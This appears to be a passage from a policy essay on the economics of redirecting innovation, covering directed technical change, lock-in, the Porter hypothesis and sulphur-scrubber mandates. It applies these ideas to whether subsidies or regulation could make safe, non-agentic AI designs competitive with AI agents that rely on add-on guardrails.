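Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) · (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) · (Lc/Ld) · (Ac/Ad).

The letters c and d stand for clean and dirty. Π is a scientist's expected profit, η the chance of success, p the price of what the technology produces, L the number of workers who use it, and A the average quality of its machines. The constant α measures how heavily production relies on machines.

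Scientists are drawn to technologies that are already advanced, because a 10% improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10% improvement to a bad one. They are also drawn to technologies with a large workforce, because more workers means more customers for the machine. But prices draw them toward the less advanced technology, since it produces less and its output sells for more.

The balance depends on how readily buyers replace one technology's output with the other's. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. The two outputs are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements, which buyers want together, if it is below 1. Apart from a small correction for the current year's progress, the formula reduces to

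Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) · (Ac/Ad)^((1−α)(ε−1)).

Suppose that clean machines are half as good as dirty ones, that research on either is equally likely to succeed, and that α is one third. If ε is 3, clean research earns about 40% as much as dirty research, so all the scientists work on dirty technology. The gap then widens, and clean research earns even less the next year. If ε is 0.5, clean research earns 26% more than dirty research, so scientists work on clean technology until it catches up.

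With ε at 3, a subsidy would have to raise the profit from clean research by about 150% to attract the scientists. Once they have moved, clean machines improve while dirty ones stay the same, so the subsidy needed shrinks, falling to about 35% when clean machines are 80% as good as dirty ones. After clean machines catch up, scientists stay without a subsidy because the clean technology now has the lead, so a temporary subsidy can redirect research permanently.

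A temporary policy can still last a long time. If clean machines improve by 2% a year, they take 35 years to close a gap of one half, compared with about seven years at 10%.

Dirty production can keep growing even after research moves to clean technology. It stops growing only if ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 in this example. At an ε of 1.2, scientists would stay with the clean technology after the subsidy ended, but dirty output would still grow at about a fifth of the growth rate of clean machines, because a richer economy would buy more of both outputs. Preventing that growth takes permanent regulation. If the two outputs are complements, a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect even on research, and dirty output can stop growing only if the whole economy does.

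Acemoglu and colleagues also consider research that only makes existing machines cleaner. Such research complements the dirty technology rather than replacing it, so the subsidy has to be permanent and it slows growth. Add-on safeguards for AI agents look much like this case, because even a good guardrail leaves the agent in place and gives researchers no reason to stop improving the agent. A safe architecture could in principle benefit from a temporary subsidy, but only if customers would accept it in place of an agent. They might accept a system that only makes predictions for answering medical questions, but probably not for writing and testing software.

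In AI, one technology's lead over another may tend to grow less than the model predicts. In the model's basic version, progress on one technology does not help the other, an assumption Acemoglu and colleagues think is reasonable for fossil fuels and renewable energy. Agentic and non-agentic AI systems have much more in common, so a good deal of the research on one probably helps the other.

In the model, the best policy combines a tax on dirty production, to reduce current pollution, with a subsidy for clean research, to steer future innovation. A government that used only the tax would generally have to set it higher, because the tax would also have to steer research, and consumption would fall more than necessary. By the same logic, a legal limit on dangerous AI systems could be milder if governments were already funding research on alternatives.

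### What the redirected researchers would have done

Researchers who move to clean technology stop working on something else. Acemoglu and colleagues build this into their model by assuming a fixed number of scientists, so each one who takes up clean research gives up dirty research. The economy grows more slowly than it otherwise would while the clean technology catches up. They measure this slowdown by how long the economy takes to reach the output it would otherwise have reached in one year. If ε, the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs, is 3 and machines improve by 2% a year, it takes three years when clean machines are half as good as dirty ones, six when they are a quarter as good and 18 when they are a tenth as good. Delaying the move makes the slowdown longer because the gap keeps growing in the meantime.

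The car data suggest that the real trade-off can be large as well. The estimates of Aghion and colleagues imply that a 10% rise in fuel prices goes with about 600 more clean patents and 1,000 fewer dirty ones, in a sample of 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents. By 2005 firms were filing 60% as many clean patents as dirty ones, a ratio at which the gain and the loss roughly cancel out. Higher fuel prices seem to have shifted car firms' inventions from dirty to clean more than they changed the total number.

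If subsidies for energy research draw researchers away from other work, the harm depends on how valuable that work was. Popp estimates that the median energy patent eventually saved the industries that used it $14.5 million, while they spent an average of $2.25 million on research per patent. He finds these returns comparable to those in other fields. If a subsidy draws a researcher away from equally valuable work, society therefore gains only the extra benefit of cleaner energy. A subsidy that brings in new researchers is worth much more. The same is true of funding for non-agentic AI, since some of the people it attracts might otherwise have worked on making agents safer.

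### Arthur's adopters

Users can also give a technology a lasting lead. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models people choosing in turn between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it.

Suppose half of all buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B. Buyers get 10 points from the technology they prefer or 7 from the other, plus 2 points for each earlier buyer of the technology they choose. The first two buyers happen to prefer A and take it. The third prefers B and would get 10 points from it, since nobody has bought it yet. But A would now give them 7 + 4 = 11 points, so they take A. Every later buyer takes A too, whichever technology they naturally prefer.

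If the first two buyers had both preferred B, the market would have gone to B. If they had disagreed, neither technology would have had a lead. Because buyers arrive in random order, each new pair has an even chance of deciding the winner if the market is still undecided, and the chance that it remains undecided after ten buyers is about 3%. An observer who knew everything about both technologies couldn't have predicted the winner, because it depended on the order in which buyers arrived.

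Buyers can settle on one technology even when another would have become more valuable if they had adopted it instead. Arthur gives an example in which all buyers have the same tastes and choose between technologies A and B. A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 point with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 points over the same number. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34. No buyer made a mistake, because being the first to choose B would have left any of them worse off.

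This case also shows why early intervention is cheaper. If the values rise smoothly between Arthur's figures, a government acting at the very start would have to compensate 20 buyers of B with a total of 63 points, after which B would be the better choice without help. If it waited until 100 people had adopted A, it would have to compensate 54 buyers with about 435 points. This compensation is a learning investment, as in experience curves, and it grows with delay because A keeps improving as more people adopt it.

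### The light-water reactor

Robin Cowan applied this theory to nuclear power in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). In the early 1950s engineers were considering many kinds of reactor, which differed in what they used to carry heat away and to slow neutrons down. The US Navy chose light (ordinary) water reactors for its submarines, largely because they could be compact. The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in 1955.

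The US government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, partly to show leadership in peaceful nuclear technology during the Cold War. The Navy's programme had a light-water design that was nearly ready, and the plant that opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 used it. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse lost money selling light-water plants at fixed prices, but the sales helped persuade electricity companies that the technology was mature. Britain and France had developed gas-cooled reactors and Canada a heavy-water reactor, but light water had a long lead by the time these could compete for orders abroad. France abandoned its own design and switched to light water at the end of the 1960s.

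Cowan cites engineers and economists who thought gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors would have been better than light-water reactors for civilian use. Their view is hard to prove because no rival design received as much development. Light water can't have kept its lead simply by getting cheaper, since US nuclear electricity generally became more expensive. Trained engineers, established suppliers and buyers' expectations of falling costs probably mattered more.

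For a safer technology, the most useful part of this history is how the first customer's needs affect later designs. The space programme helped solar power get started because satellites and houses need much the same thing from a solar panel. The Navy bought reactors for submarines, where compactness matters much more than in a power station, and this may have pushed civilian nuclear power towards the wrong design.

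### Do inferior technologies really survive?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued for decades that economists see harmful lock-in far too readily. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which is said to have beaten a faster layout by August Dvorak only because typists had already learned QWERTY. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) traced much of the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard to wartime Navy tests in which Dvorak seems to have been involved. A more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists.

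In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a market has failed only if a better option was known and there was a practical way to reach it that nobody took. The past influences almost every choice of technology, often harmlessly, so that influence alone isn't a failure. Neither is a choice people later regret but couldn't have known was worse at the time, which may be true of light-water reactors. Liebowitz and Margolis find few if any convincing cases that meet their standard.

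They also point to leading products that lost to rivals. Sony's Betamax video recorder reached the market before VHS, but VHS tapes could hold a whole film, and VHS won. In software, Microsoft Excel displaced Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft Word displaced WordPerfect, even though users had files and habits tied to the older products.

Arthur's buyers also get less help than real buyers can. A company that owned technology B could pay the first 20 buyers their 63 points and recover the money from later buyers, who would gain much more than that. Companies do this whenever they sell a new product at a loss to build a market. General Electric and Westinghouse did it for light-water reactors, so the tactic can also strengthen a technology that is already ahead.

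Liebowitz and Margolis's criticism works best for products whose benefits go to the people who buy them. Buyers of VHS recorders got the longer recordings themselves, so the maker could charge for them. Much of the benefit of a safer AI system would go to people who never buy it, and its developer couldn't charge them or easily stop rivals from copying what it learned. An investor might therefore refuse to fund the early losses even if society would gain many times the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis give good reason to doubt that a design is behind merely because of bad luck, but the displaced leaders they describe lost to products that customers preferred, so those cases don't show whether a product could win by being safer for everyone else.

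### Backing one design or several

A government that wants to overcome lock-in has to decide whether to concentrate its money on one technology. Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, combine experience curves with Harry Markowitz's theory of how to spread money over financial investments. Investors benefit from holding several shares because gains on one may offset losses on another. Technologies differ from shares in that buying more of a technology tends to make it cheaper, which is a reason to put everything into one.

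In their model, a technology's unit cost after q more units is

c = c₀ · (z₀ / (z₀ + q))^b · e^η,

where c₀ is the starting cost, z₀ is past output, b is the experience exponent and η is a random shock. A planner has to buy a fixed total from two technologies and minimises

E(V) + λ · Var(V).

V is the total bill, E is its expected value, and Var is its variance, which measures how uncertain the bill is. The number λ measures how much the planner dislikes uncertainty. When λ = 0, the best plan is to buy only one technology, but as λ grows, it becomes better to buy some of both.

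Way and colleagues model a planner choosing between a cheap, mature technology and a young rival that costs twice as much. The mature technology has 100 times as much past output and a learning rate of about 10%, compared with 13% for the newcomer. The planner should buy none of the newcomer unless total demand is at least 20 times the newcomer's past output. A planner who ignores risk should switch to it completely, but only once demand reaches about 40 times that output. With high demand and a moderate dislike of risk, the best plan gives most of the order to the newcomer and up to 40% to the mature technology. Small purchases of a promising technology can therefore be a waste, because they don't increase its output enough to bring its cost down sufficiently.

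The best plan can also change abruptly. In another example, two technologies start out equally cheap and equally mature, and a moderately cautious planner should give the first about 80% of the order. If the second's learning rate rises from just under 39% to just over, the first's best share drops to about 20%. Real estimates of learning rates, even for solar panels, are far too imprecise to distinguish these two cases. When two designs look about equally good, a planner who follows the formula could easily put most of the money into the wrong one.

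The best choice also depends on how much the planner values future savings. Way and colleagues extend the example of the mature and young technologies to two periods of 30 to 40 years each. A planner who has little aversion to risk and values future savings almost as much as present ones should buy only the young technology from the start. If the planner discounts the future by about 3% a year, they should buy only the mature technology in both periods.

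Diversification helps less when the same shocks affect both technologies. AI designs that depend on the same chips and training methods are likely to share shocks, although they could still fail for different reasons. The model also leaves out spillovers between designs. If progress on each design helped the others, supporting several would be cheaper.

Testing several technologies before choosing one doesn't guarantee a good choice either. Way and colleagues describe a 1991 model by Cowan in which a planner tests two technologies of unknown quality. Even under the best possible testing policy, the planner eventually settles on one, and a run of bad early results can lead the planner to choose the wrong one.

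## The Porter hypothesis and what it would have to show

Subsidies and early purchases of an expensive technology cost somebody money, at least at first. In 1991, Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that strict environmental rules often make the companies that obey them more competitive, a claim economists call the *Porter hypothesis*. If the same were true of AI safety, a law requiring safe designs could pay for itself, and developers might keep using those designs even if the law were repealed. Economists still disagree about the hypothesis, partly because people mean different things by it.

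### Porter's claim

Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, argue in detail that well-designed standards lead companies to innovations that recover part of the cost of complying, and sometimes more than the full cost. They call these gains *innovation offsets* and expect them to be common because pollution is usually a waste of resources, such as chemicals that a factory bought and then poured into a river.

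One of their examples is the Robbins Company, a jewellery maker in Massachusetts that faced closure for violating its wastewater permits. A conventional treatment plant would have cost about $500,000 and met only the current limits. Robbins instead spent $220,000 on a system that cleaned and reused its plating water. This cut water use from 500,000 gallons a week to 500 and saved more than $115,000 a year, so it paid for itself in about two years even compared with doing nothing. The recycled water was also 40 times cleaner than city water, which improved the plating.

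Porter and van der Linde think strict rules can cost companies less than mild ones, once offsetting savings are counted. A company can often meet a mild rule by treating its waste at the end of the pipe, which adds a cost and changes little else. A strict rule may make it redesign the whole process, which produces the largest savings. In AI, the closest equivalent to end-of-pipe treatment is an add-on safeguard, and the closest to a redesigned process is a safe architecture.

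### Three versions

Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, separated three claims that people were making under Porter's name:

- The *weak* version is that regulation prompts certain kinds of innovation, such as cheaper ways to meet the new requirement.
- The *narrow* version is that flexible rules, which set a result and let firms decide how to reach it, prompt more innovation than rules that prescribe a method.
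- The *strong* version is that the gains from this innovation exceed the cost of complying, so regulation leaves firms more profitable.

The weak version sounds like good news for firms, but Jaffe and Palmer point out that it implies a loss. Suppose a firm chooses the most profitable option from everything it could do, a set S, and a rule then shrinks the set to S′. If π is profit,

max π over S′ ≤ max π over S.

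The best option remaining under the rule can't be better than the firm's old choice, because the firm could have picked it before. Research can make the loss smaller but can't turn it into a gain. The strong version can therefore be true only if the firm wasn't already choosing its best option, or if its profit also depends on other firms' behaviour and the rule changes that behaviour.

For a given firm and rule, the strong version needs all of the following:

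1. There is an innovation that would satisfy the rule and also raise the firm's profit.
2. The firm would not have adopted it without the rule, or would have done so much later.
3. The rule leads the firm to this innovation and not just to an end-of-pipe fix.
4. The gain exceeds the whole cost of complying, including failed research and the other projects the firm gave up.

Porter's claim about competitiveness also requires that rivals in countries without the rule don't get the same benefit for free. Robbins seems to meet the four conditions on the list, and the dispute is about how often other firms do.

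### Why would firms miss a profit?

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, argued that offsets are special cases and tiny compared with the cost of pollution control. They reasoned from economic theory that a profit-seeking firm will already have adopted any profitable innovation, without needing a law. According to The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the exchange, *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they also cited estimated offsets of less than $2 billion, against the $102 billion the United States spent on pollution control in 1992. Dow and three other companies whose successes Porter and van der Linde had cited reported that regulation was a significant net cost to them.

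Porter and van der Linde reply that cost studies routinely leave out the benefits of innovation. That may well be true, but the $2 billion estimate would have to be more than fifty times too low for offsets to have covered the national cost.

Porter and van der Linde argue that companies routinely miss profitable improvements, although economists like to say that someone would already have made them. When the US Environmental Protection Agency advised companies on efficient lighting, nearly 80% of the resulting projects paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies hadn't carried them out before. In a study of 29 chemical plants, only one of 181 measures to reduce waste raised costs. This second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the plants had chosen to carry out these measures, so most were likely to be profitable, and the plants named waste disposal costs as a motive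 more often than regulation.

*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) reviews later economists' theories of why a profitable innovation might go unused. In some of these theories, a manager might put off a worthwhile project because the effort comes now and the reward later, or exaggerate the cost of a new technology to get a bigger budget from the firm's owners. A legal deadline makes both the delay and the exaggeration harder.

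Other theories assume that every firm maximises its profit, and explain the missed gains by *spillovers*, here the benefits of one firm's research that go to its rivals. Suppose each of two firms can spend $10 million a year on research worth $8 million to itself and $8 million to the other. Neither will do it alone, because it would lose $2 million. If a rule makes both do it, each gets $16 million for its $10 million and gains $6 million.

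Coordination can fail in a similar way when customers can't tell which products are cleaner. The first firm to improve pays the cost but can't charge more. If customers judge the industry as a whole, a rule that makes every firm improve can raise the price they will pay for all the industry's products.

These theories show that the strong version is possible, but not that it is common. Ambec and colleagues also cite David Popp's explanation of why the two sides' evidence looks so different. The returns to research are very uneven, so a few projects save far more than they cost while the average project does not. Someone who collects success stories will find plenty even if regulation is expensive overall.

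### The evidence for each version

The weak version has the best support. *Innovation and the International Diffusion of Environmentally Responsive Technology* (Lanjouw and Mody, 1996) found that innovation responded to spending on pollution control in the United States, Japan and Germany in the 1970s and 1980s. Jaffe and Palmer put the delay in that response at one to two years. Environmental patents remained only 0.6% to 3% of all patents.

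Jaffe and Palmer's own study covered all industrial research, whether or not it concerned the environment. They followed US manufacturing industries from the mid-1970s to 1991. When an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 10%, its research spending rose by about 1.5% soon afterwards. A simple comparison between industries gives the opposite result, because high-tech industries do a lot of research and spend relatively little on pollution control.

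The number of patents didn't change detectably. By contrast, the later studies in Ambec and colleagues' review that count only environmental patents all find an increase. Both results would make sense if regulation mostly moved inventors from other problems to environmental ones, as higher fuel prices seem to have done in the car industry. Jaffe and Palmer couldn't tell whether regulation had prompted useful extra research or an expensive diversion. Their measure of regulation was also imperfect, since an industry that finds a cheap way to comply spends less and so looks lightly regulated.

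They couldn't test the narrow version, because almost all US environmental rules prescribed methods as well as goals. Paul Lanoie and colleagues later used a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries and found more innovation under standards that set a required result than under those that prescribe a technology. But environmental taxes, which leave firms even freer, had no clear effect on whether firms invested in environmental research. The narrow version is popular with economists, but the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect.

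Lanoie and colleagues used the same survey to test each link in the strong version. Firms that faced stricter regulation innovated more, and this innovation improved their business performance. However, regulation also hurt performance directly, and the gain from innovation offset only part of that harm.

Timing may explain some of the negative results, since many studies compare regulation and productivity in the same year, before any research could have raised productivity. In a study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, Lanoie and two colleagues found that stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year, but that by the fourth year later gains had more than offset the loss. When Ambec and colleagues wrote their review, this was the only study to follow the effect over several years.

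Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect, which could mean a small gain, a small loss or a poor measurement. Positive effects were more likely in studies of whole countries or regions than in studies of firms or industries, which Cohen and Tubb consider consistent with the strong version. Another explanation is that regulation can drive some firms out of the market and shift production to more productive ones, as the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes. A country's average productivity would then rise even if no surviving firm had invented anything, and the firms that closed would have had no offsetting gain.

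*Top OECD performers in green growth* (2025) describes a study of industry in 24 countries in which stricter rules went with faster growth in green productivity up to a point and slower growth beyond it. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, cite research of this kind to support the strong version. But green productivity includes reductions in pollution, so it can rise while the firm's profit falls.

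*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) cites Dutch research by George van Leeuwen and Pierre Mohnen in which firms with innovations that saved resources had higher labour productivity, while firms with innovations that only reduced pollution had lower productivity. This is roughly what one would expect if the savings that offset the cost of complying come from eliminating waste. Research reviewed in *Grow and Pollute but Invest and Clean* (2026) suggests that firms' finances and managers also influence whether they respond to a rule by upgrading their technology or by delaying compliance.

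### Cheap enough to require, or cheap enough to choose

A law could make a safe AI design much cheaper even if the strong version of the Porter hypothesis is false. Suppose a task costs $1.00 with an ordinary AI agent and $1.50 with a safer design. A government requires the safer design, developers work on it, and its cost falls to $1.05. The safety tax has dropped from 50% to 5%. This requires only that the weak version is true and that the research succeeds in lowering the cost.

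That second condition is not guaranteed. Research spending rose in Jaffe and Palmer's data without any visible rise in patents, and developers might put their effort into documents that satisfy a regulator instead of a cheaper design. But costs often turn out lower than people expect. Porter and van der Linde mention that the pulp and paper industry predicted new rules would cost $16.40 a ton, and the actual cost was $4.00 to $5.50. Part of the difference is probably exaggeration, since the industry made the estimate itself. The rules still cost money, so this is not an example of the strong version.

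If the government then repeals the law, a developer can save five cents a task by going back to the ordinary agent. For developers to stay with the safer design by choice, its cost has to fall to $1.00, or customers have to pay at least five cents more for it. This is close to the strong version, which also requires developers to earn back what they spent on complying. If they spent $200 million on research, that money is gone whichever design they use, so it doesn't affect whether they keep the safer one.

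The strong version can also be true without leading to voluntary use. In the example of the two firms that share the benefits of research, both are better off under the rule, but each would stop spending as soon as it ended. A law could be temporary if it only makes managers notice a profitable opportunity, but it may have to be permanent if it solves a spillover or coordination problem.

Porter and van der Linde expect offsets mainly because they see pollution as waste, and this reasoning applies only partly to AI. An agent that deletes a customer's files by mistake is a bad product, so preventing this benefits the customer, much as saving water benefited Robbins. But preventing an AI system from helping a stranger build a weapon mostly benefits people who aren't customers. A non-agentic design also gives up the ability to act, which is hard to see as waste.

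The theories about spillovers and coordination seem to fit AI better. Developers can learn from one another's safety research, and customers who can't judge the safety of a particular system may lose trust in all AI systems after an accident. If these are the reasons developers underinvest in safety, a law might leave them better off, but probably only while it stays in force.

A law in one country may also put that country's developers at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. Porter and van der Linde accept that strict rules give exporters a head start only if other countries move in the same direction. A US law led American firms to become skilled at cleaning up abandoned waste sites, but this skill does little for their exports if no other country requires such clean-ups. Meyers and de Streel make a similar point about the European Union's AI Act, which few other countries have copied.

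### Privacy law and AI law

*Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis* covers 1,035 publications on the Porter hypothesis from 1993 to 2025, but Meyers and de Streel found very little research on whether the hypothesis applies to digital regulation. Chatterjee (2023) applied it to AI in *Let's not forget Porter's Hypothesis when regulating AI*, suggesting that AI rules could encourage safer innovation, especially in health care and education. His evidence came from other industries, including dyes and chemicals.

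Most of the evidence from the digital sector concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. European lawmakers hoped it would create a strong European industry in privacy technology. Meyers and de Streel report that it didn't, and that the United States now leads the field. They attribute this largely to risk capital and flexible labour laws. The demand a rule creates can therefore fund innovation in another country, which is bad industrial policy but might be acceptable for AI safety.

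*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026) reviews the effects on companies. In one study covering 61 countries, profits fell by an average of 8% at firms with heavy exposure to EU markets. They fell further at small technology firms, while large IT service providers saw no significant decline. Some firms moved from radically new products to small improvements, although demand for privacy technology also grew. A shift towards small improvements would weaken the hope that regulation will produce a new AI architecture.

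*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It counts applications to the European Patent Office before and after three EU policies: the GDPR, the European Green Deal on climate and the AI Act. It then repeats the count for only those patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, which it treats as a sign of quality. The table shows how much patenting grew.

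| Patents | EU, all | US, all | EU, filtered | US, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, around the GDPR | +22.6% | +47.4% | +70.9% | +44.2% |
| Green technology, around the Green Deal | +20.2% | +3.2% | +20.5% | +8.2% |
| Core AI, around the AI Act | +97.9% | +78.6% | +126.7% | +104.9% |

European patenting didn't fall in any of the three fields, which is evidence against the claim that EU rules stop innovation, but much weaker evidence that the rules helped. The AI figures compare the 2016–2020 average with 2021 alone. The European Commission only proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024, so the comparison can't show the law's effect.

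Tomić and Dragičević also compared the EU with a weighted mix of other countries whose patenting had followed a similar path. After the GDPR, the EU's share of privacy patents was 4.6 percentage points lower than this comparison predicted, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The difference for AI was positive but also wasn't statistically significant.

They suggest that regulation works better when governments also fund the technology, as they did with the Green Deal and AI but not with privacy. This is plausible, but once they filter the patents, Europe does better than the United States in privacy too, so there is no shortfall to attribute to a lack of funding. Patent counts also don't show whether protecting privacy became cheaper, which is what matters for a safety tax.

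Vinals Musquera and Brennen think the evidence is clearer on the effects of regulatory uncertainty than on the effects of regulation itself. Firms delay investment when they don't know what the rules will be or how regulators will enforce them. Delays can be worst for the newest products. In the United States, the first medical device of a new kind takes about a third longer to get approval than the devices that follow it, though clear guidance from the regulator shortens the wait. A new AI architecture might face the same problem if regulators had learned to assess only agents with filters.

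### Somewhere to move to

Meyers and de Streel wrote their paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft. They argue that regulation can lead to innovation only if firms have a viable alternative to what they do now, or a credible way to develop one, and they think people often overlook this condition. Carbon prices encouraged innovation because renewable energy, electrification and more efficient processes were already emerging. Without such options, carbon prices would have worked mainly as a tax. Firms with no alternative pay more, cut other investments or leave the market.

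By this standard, a legal requirement for guardrails on AI agents looks more promising than a ban on agents. Developers already know how to build filters and monitors, but if they had to stop selling agents, they would have nothing comparable to sell for work that involves taking action. Scientist AI, one possible alternative, is still unfinished. In such cases, Meyers and de Streel recommend combining regulation with research funding or public procurement, so that firms have something to switch to.

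The flexible rules that Porter favoured are also harder to write for AI. A regulator can measure a factory's emissions and let the factory decide how to reduce them. Meyers and de Streel point out that the harms digital rules address are much harder to measure. A regulator who can't measure the result will be tempted to prescribe a method, and the available methods will mostly be today's add-on safeguards. That could lower the cost of those safeguards while making it harder for a safe architecture to compete.

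It is also hard to know in advance whether a viable alternative exists. In 1990 the American electronics company Raytheon had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists at first thought that eliminating the chemicals completely would be impossible, but they eventually found a reusable cleaning agent that cost less to use and improved the average quality of the boards. Porter and van der Linde are confident that Raytheon would never have adopted it without the ban. If a regulator had asked the company beforehand whether it had an alternative, it would probably have said no.

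## What emissions mandates did to the cost of clean technology

The ban that Raytheon faced was a *technology-forcing standard*, a legal requirement that existing technology can't meet, or can't meet at an acceptable cost, when the government sets it. Most of the evidence on how such standards affect costs comes from American rules on air pollution. From 1970 these rules required much cleaner power stations and cars than American companies were building, and some of the equipment that met them became much cheaper. Other mandates were less successful. Airbags became standard about fifteen years later than the government had planned, and California withdrew most of its first requirement for electric cars.

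### Scrubbers

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, a gas that irritates the throat and causes acid rain. A *scrubber* removes it from a power station's exhaust. The usual kind exposes the exhaust to wet limestone, which reacts with the gas to form solid gypsum. London power stations had scrubbers as early as 1926, but in 1971 only three units were operating at American power stations. A company that installed a scrubber paid the whole cost, while most of the benefit went to other people.

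Federal rules gave power companies a reason to buy.

| Year | Rule | Effect on scrubbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–71 | National limits on sulphur dioxide in the air, and an emissions limit for new plants about 75% below the average | Companies could use a scrubber or burn low-sulphur coal |
| 1977–79 | New coal plants must remove 70% to 90% of their sulphur dioxide | In effect, every new coal plant needed a scrubber |
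| 1990 | A national cap on emissions, with permits that companies could trade | Existing plants had to cut emissions by about 40%, and most switched to low-sulphur coal |

The 1970 law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set the air quality limits without considering whether companies could afford or even achieve them. Power companies challenged this and lost at the Supreme Court in 1976. Over the decade, the number of American firms selling scrubbers grew from one to sixteen.

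*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) examines the effect of emissions mandates on US patents for sulphur dioxide control. There were at most four such patents a year before 1970, although the government had funded research since 1955, and at least 76 a year after 1970.

They then compared regulation with public research spending by running separate regressions on the same patents. They represented regulation with a variable that was on in years when inventors were probably responding to a new law and off once things returned to normal. That variable explained 39% of the variance in patents, and public research spending explained 4%.

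This is a weak test of what caused the inventions. Taylor and colleagues chose when to switch the regulation variable on, which made it easier to match to the patents than the spending figures were. For example, they included a failed 1987 attempt to change the law, which the experts they interviewed credited with a burst of patents in 1988. Public concern about pollution also rose around 1970 and could have encouraged both the laws and the inventions.

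Research spending wasn't independent of the rules either. It peaked in 1975, when the EPA was trying to prove that scrubbers worked so that its standard would survive further lawsuits. Some of the money paid for a test site with three prototypes, which was key to the design that power stations now use around the world. A regression on yearly patent counts would capture little of such a project's effect. Fifteen years of public research without a market produced very few patents, but the figures don't show that the market would have produced good scrubbers without the research.

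The strictness of the rules also affected which designs inventors worked on. In the early 1970s many were developing ways to clean coal before burning it, which removed less than 30% of the sulphur. Patents on coal cleaning fell steeply after the 1979 rule made that level too low for new plants. Inventors turned to dry scrubbers, which used less water and cost less than wet ones, and removed 80% to 90% of the sulphur. They expected Congress to require dry scrubbers at older plants. The 1990 law instead let companies combine low-sulphur coal with a few highly effective wet scrubbers, and the expected market disappeared. Developers who prepare for a rule can lose their investment if the government chooses a different one.

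### What happened to the cost

The first American scrubbers broke down often. Minerals built up inside them, and workers sometimes had to clear the blockage with jackhammers or dynamite. Power companies gradually learned to put chemical engineers or specially trained operators in charge of the scrubbers instead of the boiler crew. Taylor and colleagues report that at 88 plants with at least twelve years' experience, the cost of operating and maintaining scrubbers fell by 17% each time the total electricity generated with them doubled. This is learning by doing in the narrow sense, and it could only start once the law had made plants install scrubbers.

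The cost of building a scrubber is harder to compare over time, because it depends on the size of the plant and the coal it burns. Rubin, Yeh and colleagues (2004), in *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies*, therefore tracked the cost of a scrubber that removes 90% of the sulphur dioxide at a new 500-megawatt plant burning coal with 3.5% sulphur. They took their figures from engineering studies by a government-owned power company and later by the industry's research institute. They adjusted for inflation and used a computer model to correct for small differences between the studies. The cost fell by 11% with each doubling of the world's scrubber capacity.

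They did the same for *selective catalytic reduction*, which removes nitrogen oxides, a cause of both acid rain and smog. It injects ammonia into the exhaust, and a catalyst helps the ammonia turn the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The learning rate was 12%. Both rates are a little below the median of 16% that earlier reviews found for energy technologies, so equipment that people bought because of a law got cheaper almost as fast as equipment they wanted anyway.

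The estimates rest on only a few cost studies each. In *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis*, Rubin, Taylor and colleagues (2004) report that the scrubber curve explains 79% of the variation in its data. They also note that the figures are prices to the buyer, so some of the fall may reflect competition between suppliers. On the other hand, the standard job leaves out improvements in quality, because new scrubbers now routinely remove 95% or more of the sulphur dioxide and the curve does not count removal above 90%.

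Experience curves can mislead because falling prices may increase sales, rather than the other way around. Scrubbers mostly avoid this problem, because few companies would have bought one without the law. Some of the decline in cost may have come from outside progress, such as better materials, but much of it came from simpler designs and a better understanding of scrubber chemistry. It's hard to see who would have paid for that work if nobody had needed scrubbers.

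The capital cost of a scrubber halved in about twenty years, and most of the drop came before the 1990 law introduced tradable permits. Taylor and colleagues think this is evidence against the popular view that permits encourage more innovation than uniform standards, though they concede that by 1990 scrubbers may have been too mature to improve much under any policy.

The scrubber curve begins in 1976, so it leaves out scrubbers' first few years. In a later paper, *A review of uncertainties in technology experience curves* (2012), Yeh and Rubin point out that costs often rise when a technology first enters commercial use, as they did for scrubbers, because early designs need expensive changes before they work reliably. If a design's cost rises by a quarter and then falls by 11% per doubling, output has to double about twice to bring the cost back to where it started. A government that judged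 a mandate by its first few years could easily conclude that the mandate had failed.

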